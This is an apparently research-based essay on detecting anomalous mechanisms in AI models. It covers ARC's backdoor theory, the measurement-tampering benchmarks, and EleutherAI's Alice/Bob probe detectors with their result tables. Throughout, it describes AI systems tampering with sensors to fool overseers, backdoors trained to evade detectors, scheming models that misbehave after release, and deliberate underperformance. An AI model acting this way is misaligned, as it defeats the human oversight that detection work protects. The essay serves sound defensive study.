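ARC's later work on backdoors shows why the hint matters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector works for circuits in general, but Christiano and colleagues proved that a detector with unlimited computing time can do much better. It collects the function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and checks whether the real answer matches. This works because the attacker has changed the function's answers on so few inputs that the random sample probably includes none of them.

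The detector's error rate is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension. Here ε is the share of inputs the attacker changed, and the VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class of functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the error rate is on the order of one in a million. So the information needed to catch the backdoor is available, but an efficient detector cannot always use it. This does not refute the version with a hint, because whoever installed the backdoor knows the trigger and could write a perfect test that compares each input with it.

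A network trained by gradient descent doesn't come with a key to its structure. ARC now hopes to get the equivalent of a key by watching training and recording each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. Winer considers this necessary because analysing the finished weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled well enough.

ARC has also studied whether there is always an explanation to find. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have an explanation, and applies it to circuits. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) gives a version for neural networks, about a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network. The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts a reasonably short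 piece of advice for every network with the property, but accepts no advice for 99% of random networks.

The paper leaves open whether the conjecture is true. If it is true, checkable advice exists, but the conjecture gives no method for finding that advice or using it to decide which mechanism produced a particular output. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a "huge red flag". None of this work settles whether a fast test always exists, and it gives little reason to raise the 20%.

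### Why other methods would fail too

If no fast test can distinguish tampering from a real defence, training a reporter would fail even with perfect labels. An honest reporter would get the best possible score, but there would be no fast one for gradient descent to find. This is a deeper problem than choosing between the direct translator and the human simulator, since that choice assumes a direct translator exists.

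Interpretability would face the same limit. No matter how well researchers understood a predictor, they would need a procedure they could apply to a new plan, and by assumption no efficient one exists.

In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and in *amplification*, a person answers hard questions with help from AI assistants. Both could help people understand more complicated theories of the world than they could alone. But if the best predictor is opaque even to people with this help, developers must either use it anyway, which brings the problem back, or use a weaker system that people can understand. Using the weaker system avoids tampering, but Christiano warns that a large enough disadvantage could be catastrophic if competitors don't accept the same limits.

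Recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate another AI, would work only if people and their assistants could build sensors that a stronger predictor could not defeat. If planning with an opaque predictor is an effective way to make decisions, developers also could not avoid the issue by studying the habits a model learns in training.

Christiano's argument is strongest if no fast test exists. If one exists but nobody can derive it from the model, correct labels might still help gradient descent find it, although people can't label tampering they can't recognise. He also thinks these problems may stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems.

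### What could replace a general test

One fallback is to keep adding sensors, as in the 2021 report, until tampering is harder than guarding the diamond, and to have other AI systems look for ways to defeat the sensors. Judges would then only have to decide whether a record of actions and observations might involve tampering, rather than whether a theft took place, and they could reject anything suspicious. They could also watch for attempts to hire people or build another AI to do the tampering.

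Christiano worries that if the predictor treats a "sensor reading" as whatever ends up in a data centre, anyone who seizes the data centre can rewrite every reading and erase the evidence. He also worries that the most capable AI systems would still, in a sense, have an incentive to tamper, and that only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them. The approach is practical for weak systems, but it becomes less safe as the AI improves relative to the defenders.

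A less demanding goal is to ensure that tampering doesn't happen by accident. Suppose only one random plan in 10²⁰ would fool the sensors. A search through ten billion random plans would have about a one in ten billion chance of finding one that does. The danger would come from a component that proposes plans and steers towards tampering. The hope is that this component can distinguish tampering from doing the task properly, even if the predictor can't.

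Carmichael numbers show why this might be true. Multiplying 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 gives a Carmichael number whenever all three are prime. With k = 1, the result is 7 · 13 · 19 = 1,729. Anyone who constructs one this way already knows its factors, unlike someone who tries random numbers until one passes the primality test. But a learned proposer might get good at suggesting numbers that pass without representing their factors anywhere, and Christiano sees the equivalent for plans as the main obstacle. He could not easily turn the primality example into a case of this kind, so the problem may be a different one. An AI can also tamper by building another agent to do it, but if that agent has to tamper deliberately, a test might detect the tampering in that agent.

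The remaining fallback is to define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, detect the tampering it knows about, and check that it understands its situation well enough for this to cover the dangerous cases. Whether a number is prime may be something like a raw fact, with little internal structure for a predictor to represent. But a robbery involves people, tools and a sequence of events, and it is hard to see how a predictor could forecast the footage well without tracking them. Developers could check whether a model has this mechanical understanding, or measure how hard factual questions about the scene are for it. Christiano calls this fallback a vague catch-all. The fallback fits the vault example better than the analogy with primes does, but it needs a definition of knowledge, which ARC's 2021 report did without.

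### The cost of finding an explanation

Christiano divides ARC's plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a new case fits them. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, he calls finding them the main technical risk because he has no simple intuitive argument that it is possible. He conjectures that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model.

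The simplest version of this hope is that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and an explanation of why it treats "happy" and "smile" as related could have just as many. A person couldn't read an explanation that large, but a computer could search for it while training the model. If the model and the explanation were both found by random search, the explanation would take no longer to find than the model. If training improved the model in small steps, each step would change the explanation no more than it changed the model.

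This version is too simple, as gliders in the game of life show. The rules of the game fit in about 200 bits, but explaining a correlation might require a particular pattern of 250 cells. Explanations can therefore be far larger than the rules they explain. Christiano's fix is to also count the computation needed to run the model. Gliders matter only because the grid is large enough for them to appear by chance. If one appears at 0.004% of cells, searching about 25,000 random cells should find one, which takes less computation than simulating a large grid.

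The repair works for patterns that arise by chance each time the model runs. But much of the structure in a neural network comes from training. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. In principle, a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm determines the whole network, but running it would mean repeating the training. Winer suggests a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before, and admits these ideas are half-baked.

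The two conjectures are closely linked because an explanation specific enough to separate tampering from a real defence should provide a way to tell them apart. If no fast test exists, then no usable explanation exists either. Christiano therefore wanted to study the tests first. He thought that if he could show why fast tests always exist, a similar argument would more likely than not show that explanations are also practical to find.

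Christiano raises the objection that ARC may only have hidden the hard part of alignment inside "finding explanations", which he calls a "shell game". His main reply is that finding an explanation becomes a well-posed search problem once researchers can define and check one, whereas much of the traditional difficulty of alignment is that people can't define what they want. Even if the search failed for some models, it would give interpretability a precise goal and a way to measure progress. He expected only about 30% of ARC's research to go into the search, because a better definition would make it easier to study.

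The reply is sound for estimating a network's average output, where ARC has a precise target. ARC has no such target for anomaly detection, so part of the difficulty there is still defining one. Winer also agrees that ARC's approach can be described, very loosely, as training a second model that developers know to be honest. On that description, much of the original difficulty would lie in building the second model.

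### Do single neurons have clear jobs?

Christiano illustrates the search with a deliberately oversimplified case in which one neuron represents whether the model believes a person is in front of the camera. If the neuron tracks that belief, it will be active when the model expects the camera to show a real person and inactive when the model expects a doctored picture. He thought the hard part would be finding the neuron, and that finding the representation would still be the hard part in real models, where he expected it to be more complicated.

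Evidence from late 2026 makes this picture look somewhat less far-fetched. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 study of a small language model. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons in the much larger Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

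These figures depend on what counts as one function. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", and Cammarata counts this as a single function that grew. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against taking the percentages as precise.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron does the same thing in two very different contexts, promoting the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented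 related concepts.

An explanation can be large even when each neuron in it is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a piece of text) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Combinations can also behave unexpectedly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction in a model's activations that steered the model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it.

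A detector also needs explanations that cover rare behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions of neurons to predict whether each would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. These are good results for interpretability, but a detector that must account for 99.9% of a regularity needs much more. They also describe a neuron that mostly responds to Colorado but occasionally has a role involving tornadoes. If tampering used a rare role like this, a description of the neuron's main role would miss it.

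The evidence on finding hidden behaviour in practice is mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had trained into models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring reasoning that models don't put into words.

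Even if researchers could interpret every neuron in a network, that would not prove that a fast test always exists. A network that carried out the Fermat test could have one group of neurons for squaring, another for taking remainders and another for comparing the result with *a*. Researchers could label every neuron correctly, but they would not learn from the labels that 561 is composite.

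## Choosing test cases where the right answer is known

ARC has no algorithm to test, but researchers can try simpler detectors on models where they know which mechanism produced each output. ARC encouraged such experiments in 2022 because existing models already pose hard anomaly detection problems, though not hard versions of ELK.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs one behaviour that a model can produce through either of two known mechanisms. The trusted set contains only cases of the first mechanism, while the test set contains both. In the tests that Jenner and colleagues describe, the detector can have access to the test inputs in advance, but without labels showing which ones are anomalous. With labels, it could learn to recognise the anomalies directly, but the vault's owner can't get such labels.

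Both mechanisms should lead to the same output, or the detector could tell them apart by the output alone. The tests with Alice and Bob showed that new cases of the first mechanism should also be as unfamiliar as cases of the second. The model also has to represent the difference somewhere. Experimenters can check this by training a classifier on the model's activations with the correct labels, which they hide from the detector. If that classifier fails too, the detector's failure isn't evidence against it.

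It can be hard to know which mechanism produced a model's answer. A reader of Jenner's post suggested searching for a string of characters that makes a language model answer 170 to any sum, then adding it to the question 78 + 92. The model gives the right answer with or without the string, but apparently for different reasons. Jenner agreed that a detector should flag the string, but noted that when the answer is correct, it is unclear how much the abnormal mechanism is involved. Using sums with other answers would remove the doubt, but those cases may be much easier to detect.

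### Planted backdoors

ARC recommended a backdoor test as a first step, and it works even in tiny models. Someone trains a network to do a task on clean data and also to output large numbers on a second set of inputs. The backdoor should hardly affect the network's behaviour on clean data. The detector then has to pick out the inputs whose output is large because of the backdoor.

The test becomes much harder if the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor. For example, if the defender flags any input whose activations are far from the trusted average, the attacker can train the network to keep its activations close to that average when the trigger appears. If a defender still won reliably, ARC would regard that as meaningful evidence that people can tell mechanisms apart inside a model.

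Catching a backdoor is weaker evidence if its designer didn't try to evade the detector. Jenner and colleagues point out that attackers train a backdoored model on the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model might misbehave for the first time after release. Further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it may not help against a scheming model, which already behaved well in training. Backdoors may therefore be easier to separate from normal behaviour than tampering would be. They are most useful for ruling methods out, because a detector that misses simple backdoors is a poor candidate for detecting tampering.

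### Mechanisms that models already have

ARC also suggested looking for behaviours that ordinary language models already produce in more than one way. It gave five examples.

| What the model writes | Trusted mechanism | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A story character answers a factual question wrongly | The model doesn't know the answer | The model thinks the character doesn't know, or would lie |
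| A person answers consistently when asked the same thing in two forms | The model recognises that the question is the same | The model gives the same answer by coincidence |
| A character screams | The model thinks the character is scared | The model thinks the character is excited |
| "Yes", at least one of two statements is true | The model thinks the first is true | The model thinks the second is true |
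| One event happened at 12:03 and another at 12:04 | The model thinks they were a minute apart | The model thinks someone scheduled the second for almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

The first pair is closest to ELK, because it separates what the model believes from what it thinks someone else believes. An experimenter could label the cases by first asking the model the same questions outside a story. If it answers "Canberra" when asked directly for the capital of Australia, but has a small child in a story answer "Sydney", the wrong answer is probably not due to ignorance.

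Such labels are less certain than those for a backdoor, and the two kinds of case may differ in other ways. If the scared characters are all in haunted houses and the excited ones are all at birthday parties, a detector can separate them by topic. The test would be fairer if both kinds of character were on a rollercoaster.

Success on well-matched pairs would show that a detector can separate mechanisms that arose without anyone planting them. This is closer to the vault problem, where nobody trains tampering into the predictor as a separate behaviour. But people understand both mechanisms in each pair, and nobody is trying to make one look like the other, whereas a thief who forges a diamond is trying to make the fake look real.

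### Three toy worlds

ARC proposed three small simulated worlds that resemble the vault more closely. The first is a grid containing walls, a diamond and rocks of various weights and colours. The diamond sits on a pressure plate that measures the weight of whatever is on it, and two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push the objects around for 200 steps. Then a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge.

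A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting layout and the robot's actions. The detector has to tell whether the readings look right because the diamond stayed in place, or because diamond-coloured objects ended up in front of the cameras and something of the right weight landed on the plate. A working detector could help choose plans that trap the robber.

The second world turns the glider example into an experiment on a 100-by-100 grid, where a glider takes 200 steps to travel from one sensor to the other. Whenever the sensors are hit 200 steps apart in the trusted set, a single glider is the cause, but in the test two separate gliders sometimes produce the same timing. An agent that can send in gliders from the edge could use the detector to choose a plan that clears away debris and sends one glider along the whole diagonal.

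In the third world, a program turns 10,000 bits into a 256 by 256 pixel image. The bits specify lines, circles, squares and single dots, and a trained network reports whether there is a square near the centre. When it reports a square, the program has usually drawn one, but occasionally four stray lines form one. The detector has to tell these cases apart using the combined internal activity of the program and the network.

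In the first two worlds, a model trained only on sensor readings might never learn how the world works. ARC suggests also training it to predict the full state of the grid, in a form that people supposedly can't read. If the form were readable, an experimenter could look up where the diamond is.

These worlds provide exact answers, but ARC expects an ordinary trained classifier to solve them. A direct translator should be no harder to learn here than a human simulator, so training on labelled examples should be enough. A high score is therefore informative only if the detector was given no labelled anomalies. ARC thinks solving the worlds by anomaly detection would be difficult, and a method that succeeded would be fairly likely to work on harder cases too. Success still wouldn't show whether the method works on a predictor that has learned about people and machines from real data.

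### The measurement tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) adapts the vault example into four data sets for testing language models. Each data set has several measurements that are supposed to show whether something good happened. The measurements are always right in the trusted part of the data, but in the untrusted part they sometimes all look good when the outcome is bad. These cases are the "fakes" in the table.

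| Data set | Measurements | Actual question | Trusted part | Training examples | Fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of a simulated vault | Is the diamond there? | Programs built only from simple actions | 25,000 | 8% |
| Generated stories | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in transaction records | Did the AI in the story really make the required profit? | Stories in very simple English | 3,825 | 13% |
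| Text properties | Whether an edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Did the original text meet the condition that triggers all three edits? | Separate sets of conditions, with no edits designed to mislead | 5,313 | 2% |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests of a program | Is the program correct? | Programs of at most four lines | 113,560 | 4.5% |

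The diamond data consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. In one fake, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the vault's shine and contents. In a fake from the last data set, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first instead, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

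Roger and colleagues trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then tried to turn these predictors into tampering detectors. In the simplest approaches, they trained either the model or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict good measurements, and hoped it would give fakes lower scores. They also tried four less obvious methods.

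- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagree. The hope is that it will also recognise tampering that fooled every measurement.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted cases in which all measurements look good. It relies on fakes looking stranger than real successes.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the activations that shows whether all the measurements look good. A probe trained on the trusted set then has to use something else, perhaps the diamond.
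- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model to predict every individual measurement, but leaves untrusted cases that look entirely good out of its training on the overall verdict. This might link the verdict to the diamond without linking it to tampering.

The first method did best on most of the data sets. Its AUROC for separating real successes from fakes was 0.95 on the diamond data and 0.86 on the stories. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the diamond data but didn't work on the other three sets. On the stories, a probe trained with the correct labels was almost perfect, while probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. Probing for evidence of tampering also beat the simple approaches on text properties but scored far below the ceiling. On function correctness, none of the four methods beat the simple approaches, and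 even training with the correct labels worked poorly.

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how close the diamond scores came to those of a probe trained with the correct labels. Even a high score does not show that the method found the model's representation of the diamond. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters and trained the models on the result, the scores stayed quite similar, which suggests that the models mostly used patterns in the data rather than their knowledge of code. The intended explanation of exclusion fine-tuning is also probably wrong, because half of the procedure scored 0.90 by itself and the full procedure did no better.

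More encouragingly, the diamond detectors did about as well on programs containing kinds of action absent from training. Roger and colleagues also showed how to choose a threshold without labels, by fitting two bell curves to the detector's scores, one for fakes and one for real successes. With thresholds meant to miss 5% of fakes, the two best probes missed 3.8% and 3.5%. This method requires enough fakes to form a visible second group, so if one plan in 10,000 involved tampering, there would be almost no data for fitting the second curve.

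### What the benchmark leaves out

The best method learns from examples of tampering that failed to fool every measurement, so it is not purely anomaly detection. The vault's owner might have such examples if the AI's early attempts were clumsy, but a more careful AI might never leave two cameras disagreeing. The method also failed on a version of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe apparently learned to detect whether anyone would notice the tampering, so it missed tampering that nobody would notice.

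The scores also don't show how detectors handle plans that protect the diamond but interfere with the sensors, like pulling all five levers in Xu's example. In about half of the generated diamond data, the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good without it. Roger and colleagues kept these cases for training but left them out of the final test, because either a diamond detector or a tampering detector would remove the AI's incentive to tamper.

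No AI carried out the tampering or tried to evade detection. People wrote the actions for the diamond data, and GPT-4 wrote the stories. Asking a capable chatbot for the truth would have solved some of the tasks, and the researchers got the correct answers for the stories this way. They used smaller models to imitate a future in which a predictor understands things that people can't explain or label.

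The same team later argued, in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, that tampering should be easier to detect than other errors in human supervision. The measurements would be good enough if nobody interfered with them, so a detector only has to find interference. But the team had no precise definition of tampering to settle whether a data set has the right structure. A reviewer of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post that accompanied the paper, doubted that people could build such good measurements for most important tasks. They welcomed the benchmark but found some of its tasks convoluted, and were disappointed that so few researchers had used it.

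In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reused the diamond and story data. Probing for evidence of tampering now scored 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect the improvement came from random differences in training the predictor, and warn against comparing the scores directly with those from 2023.

Their own method, ACE, doesn't use the untrusted measurements, so it doesn't need examples of failed tampering. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted labels but confidently disagree about some unlabelled cases. Ideally, one tracks the diamond and the other tracks the measurements. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on the diamond data and clearly beat the simple approaches on the stories.

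However, ACE needs an estimate of how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues used a version that assumes a rate of at least 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes. In their other experiments, ACE did poorly when the assumed rate was well above the true one. An owner who expects tampering to be rare but doesn't know how rare would have trouble setting the rate.

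### Proposals for harder tests

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues proposed building a series of increasingly hard tests, because any one test might be a poor stand-in for the real problem. A good method should do well on all of them. Later researchers took up several of the proposals, at least in part.

| Proposal | Later work |
|---|---|
| Improve on the tampering benchmark's methods, and add difficult tasks that should still be solvable | Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and another new method on two of the existing data sets |
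| Detect backdoors as inputs arrive, especially in language models | Keenan and colleagues, among others, built detectors of this kind |
| Find out what makes a test hard | EleutherAI varied the names and difficulty of its questions, and whether detectors could study unlabelled test inputs |
| Use images altered to fool a classifier as a closer stand-in for a treacherous turn | EleutherAI ran a small experiment |

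Altered images are a useful stand-in because nobody trains the classifier to misclassify them. In EleutherAI's experiment, a detector using Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of around 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier, but did no better than chance on one designed to resist such images. EleutherAI did not test whether someone could alter the images to fool both the classifier and the detector.

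Jenner and colleagues also wanted a benchmark of natural pairs like ARC's. The Alice and Bob tests don't provide one, because researchers trained both ways of answering into the models. Johnston and colleagues, who used the same kind of model, concluded in 2025 that high-stakes use would probably require better evaluation as well as better detectors.

Other proposals are to train a model to evade the detector, or to use the detector's verdicts to train an AI not to tamper and then check whether the AI has stopped tampering or only learned to hide it. Jenner and colleagues note that this may be a harder test than some real uses require. It seems reasonable for the vault, since a search that discards every flagged plan will tend to find tampering that the detector misses.

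Tests with more realistic misbehaviour face a related difficulty. *MALT* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a collection of transcripts of AI agents, some of which misbehaved on their own and some because researchers prompted them to. The prompted examples are often obvious, and agents may be capable of subtler strategies. METR therefore regards a high score on this data as neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks. It also thinks some deliberate underperformance can't be detected from a transcript. A detector that reads activations might still catch it, but to test the detector, experimenters would need another way to identify those cases.

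## Detectors built on a model's internal activations

Between 2023 and 2025, EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors on language models that answered in one of two ways, depending on a name in the prompt. The experimenters knew which answers a detector should flag, so they could measure how well it did.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose made 96 "quirky" models by training eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice and by a fixed, often wrong rule for Bob.

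| Task | Bob's rule | What makes a question hard |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sum | The answer is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | Larger numbers |
| Decide whether a product review is positive | Look for any of 2,000 positive words | Other language models do badly on it |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Look for negation words in the second sentence | Other language models do badly on it |

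For 37 + 25, Alice accepts 62 and Bob accepts 72, but both reject 65. Both ways of answering can therefore produce the same output, which a fair test requires. Jenner and colleagues group quirky models with backdoors because Bob's name acts as a trigger. But Bob's answers depend on the question, whereas some backdoors always produce the same output.

### The 2023 detector

Mallen and Belrose built their detector without using any of Bob's answers.

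1. They took the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. For each layer of the network, they trained a linear probe to predict Alice's answer from that layer's activations.
2. For each question, they listed the outputs of all the probes. Each output is a log-odds value, which is positive if the probe favours "true" and negative if it favours "false". A model with 32 layers gives a list of 32 numbers.
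3. They fitted a Gaussian, or multidimensional bell curve, to the lists from Alice's easy questions, which means computing their average and covariance.
4. They scored each new question by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from that average.

This can work because the outputs of probes in different layers may change differently when the prompt names Bob instead of Alice. With Bob in the prompt, probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Suppose three probes give 2, 3 and 4 on a true statement with Alice in the prompt, and 2, 3 and −4 with Bob. A value of −4 is normal for a false statement, but on the trusted set the last probe's output almost never has the opposite sign from the other two, so this combination is far from the average.

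A probe trained only on Alice's cases could track either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same in those cases. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a model that had learned to tell an ally a secret bit and to tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on the ally's cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on the rival's cases, so it was almost perfectly wrong. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000, which shows that the model still represented the truth.

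The vault's owner can't train on both kinds of case, because that requires correct labels for tampering. An anomaly detector can still flag an unusual pattern of probe outputs, even if no probe tracks the truth. But if every probe followed the model's output, Bob's wrong answers would produce the same pattern as Alice's right ones, and the detector wouldn't flag them.

### Why the test uses hard questions from both

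Mallen and Belrose tested whether the detector could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Its AUROC averaged 0.94. According to EleutherAI, the AUROC was close to 0.99 on the data sets where the models had strongly learned both ways of answering.

The trusted set contains only easy questions. The test uses hard questions from both Alice and Bob, so a detector can't do well just by measuring difficulty. It could have done so if the test had compared Alice's easy questions with Bob's hard ones.

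A detector with a perfect AUROC can still flag the wrong questions if its threshold is badly set. Suppose Alice's easy questions score between 4 and 7, her hard ones between 9 and 12, and Bob's hard ones between 14 and 20. The AUROC is 1, because every hard Bob question scores higher than every hard Alice question. But an owner who has only the easy questions might set the threshold at 8, and the detector would then flag every hard question, including Alice's. Mallen and Belrose warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

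### Measuring what affects the answer

In 2024, EleutherAI repeated the test with the 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names described earlier. The 2023 detector did significantly worse, although a good probe for the answer should not be affected by the name. EleutherAI then tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B.

Activations include everything the model represents, whether or not it affects the answer. ARC's idea concerns the causes of an output, so EleutherAI also built detectors from *attribution patching*, a technique from Neel Nanda that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to the output. The parts here are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. If a head's output is a and its average output is ā, replacing a with ā changes the model's preference for "yes" over "no", s, by approximately

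Δs ≈ (ā − a) · ∂s/∂a.

For example, suppose a head's output is a single number that is 0.5 above its average, and each unit of that output raises s by 4. Replacing the output with its average would then lower s by about 2. The detector uses a list of these estimated effects instead of the activations. In principle, an unfamiliar name that doesn't affect the answer should hardly change the list.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat plain activations. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.87, and the best detector based only on attribution reached 0.85. *Probe shift*, which estimates how the same replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer, also reached 0.85. Combining attribution with activations did not significantly improve detection.

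The averages combine very different results across tasks. When the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.57, while the best attribution detector scored 0.94. On product reviews, attribution detectors did worse than chance and activation detectors were unreliable.

### Scoring a whole batch

These detectors were all *online*, meaning that they used only the trusted set and scored each new case separately. EleutherAI also tested *offline* detectors, which could use all the test questions together, without labels showing which were Bob's. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, had an average AUROC of 0.94.

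The detector first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction on the trusted set. It then finds the direction in which the test cases vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it. Bob's questions may create such a direction because the model answers all of them by the same rule, which could shift their activations in a similar way.

This advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a different kind. Offline detection also requires the anomalies to have happened already. Johnston and colleagues compare it to a setting in which people can tolerate some failures and use them to improve the detector. The vault's owner needs online detection, because even a single theft is unacceptable.

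### Worse results on a better model

EleutherAI had kept one model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of these experiments to test the methods on later. It found that detection on arithmetic worked about as well for Llama as for Mistral, but every method did poorly on all the other tasks. Llama was more capable than Mistral and made smaller errors on average.

This was partly because Llama had learned Bob's behaviour less thoroughly. It was less confident in its answers and leaned towards the truth even when the prompt named Bob. On three tasks it failed to learn the intended difference between Alice and Bob, so a detector's failure there shows little about the detector. But Llama did learn the difference for product reviews and questions about city populations, and detection was poor on those too. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these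 methods reliably catching it.

The distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob explained the scores much better. EleutherAI measured it at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / V,

where the μs are the two averages and V is the total variance of the activations. Llama had a lower S than Mistral. Johnston and colleagues later found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

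A textbook calculation (not EleutherAI's) may explain why the change comes in this range. It assumes a layer with 4,096 independent activations, each normally distributed with variance 1. If S is 0.01, the squared distance averages about 41 higher for Bob's cases than for Alice's. The standard deviation for ordinary cases is about 90, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. If S is 0.1, the difference is about 420 and the AUROC is above 0.99.

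Even when S is 0.01, the averages are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. A classifier given this line could separate Alice from Bob almost perfectly. Real activations are much less tidy, but there too a detector may fail because it isn't given the right direction, even though the activations contain the information it needs.

An owner couldn't calculate S in advance, since that requires labelled examples of Bob. EleutherAI tested whether the variance of the model's outputs, which can be calculated without those labels, could be used instead. The correlation was modest (R² = 0.21), so the owner would have little warning that a detector was going to fail.

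EleutherAI also tried describing Llama's activations in other ways. One detector used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations in terms of a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It counted the features active in a new case but never on the trusted set, which is close to Xu's idea of flagging every new internal event. Another detector used a *normalising flow*, a reversible function trained to turn activations into a simple statistical distribution. Neither did better than the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Both had been trained on Llama before its training on Alice and Bob, so they may not have captured what that later training added. After these results, EleutherAI made anomaly detection a lower priority.

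### The 2025 comparison

Johnston and colleagues brought the experiments together in 2025. They compared detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and reported these average AUROCs across tasks.

| Features | Scoring rule | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Activations | Likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.83 | – |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.76 |
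| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of new features | Online | – | 0.74 |
| Normalising flow | Probability under the flow | Online | – | 0.58 |
| Misconception probe | Probe's output | Online | 0.64 | – |
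| Rephrased question | Change in the answer | Online | 0.51 | – |

The *local outlier factor* is high for a case whose neighbourhood is sparser than those of the trusted cases nearest to it. The *likelihood ratio* compares how well a case fits two bell curves, one for the trusted data and one for the test data. The rephrasing method measures how much the model's answer changes after a prompt that suggests the answer might be no and repeats the question.

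The misconception probe learned to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. Johnston and colleagues adapted it from Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, which had worked well on models trained to defect. It worked much less well on quirky models, which follow a faulty rule rather than deliberately deceive.

Scores varied more between tasks than between most of the detectors.

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
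|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
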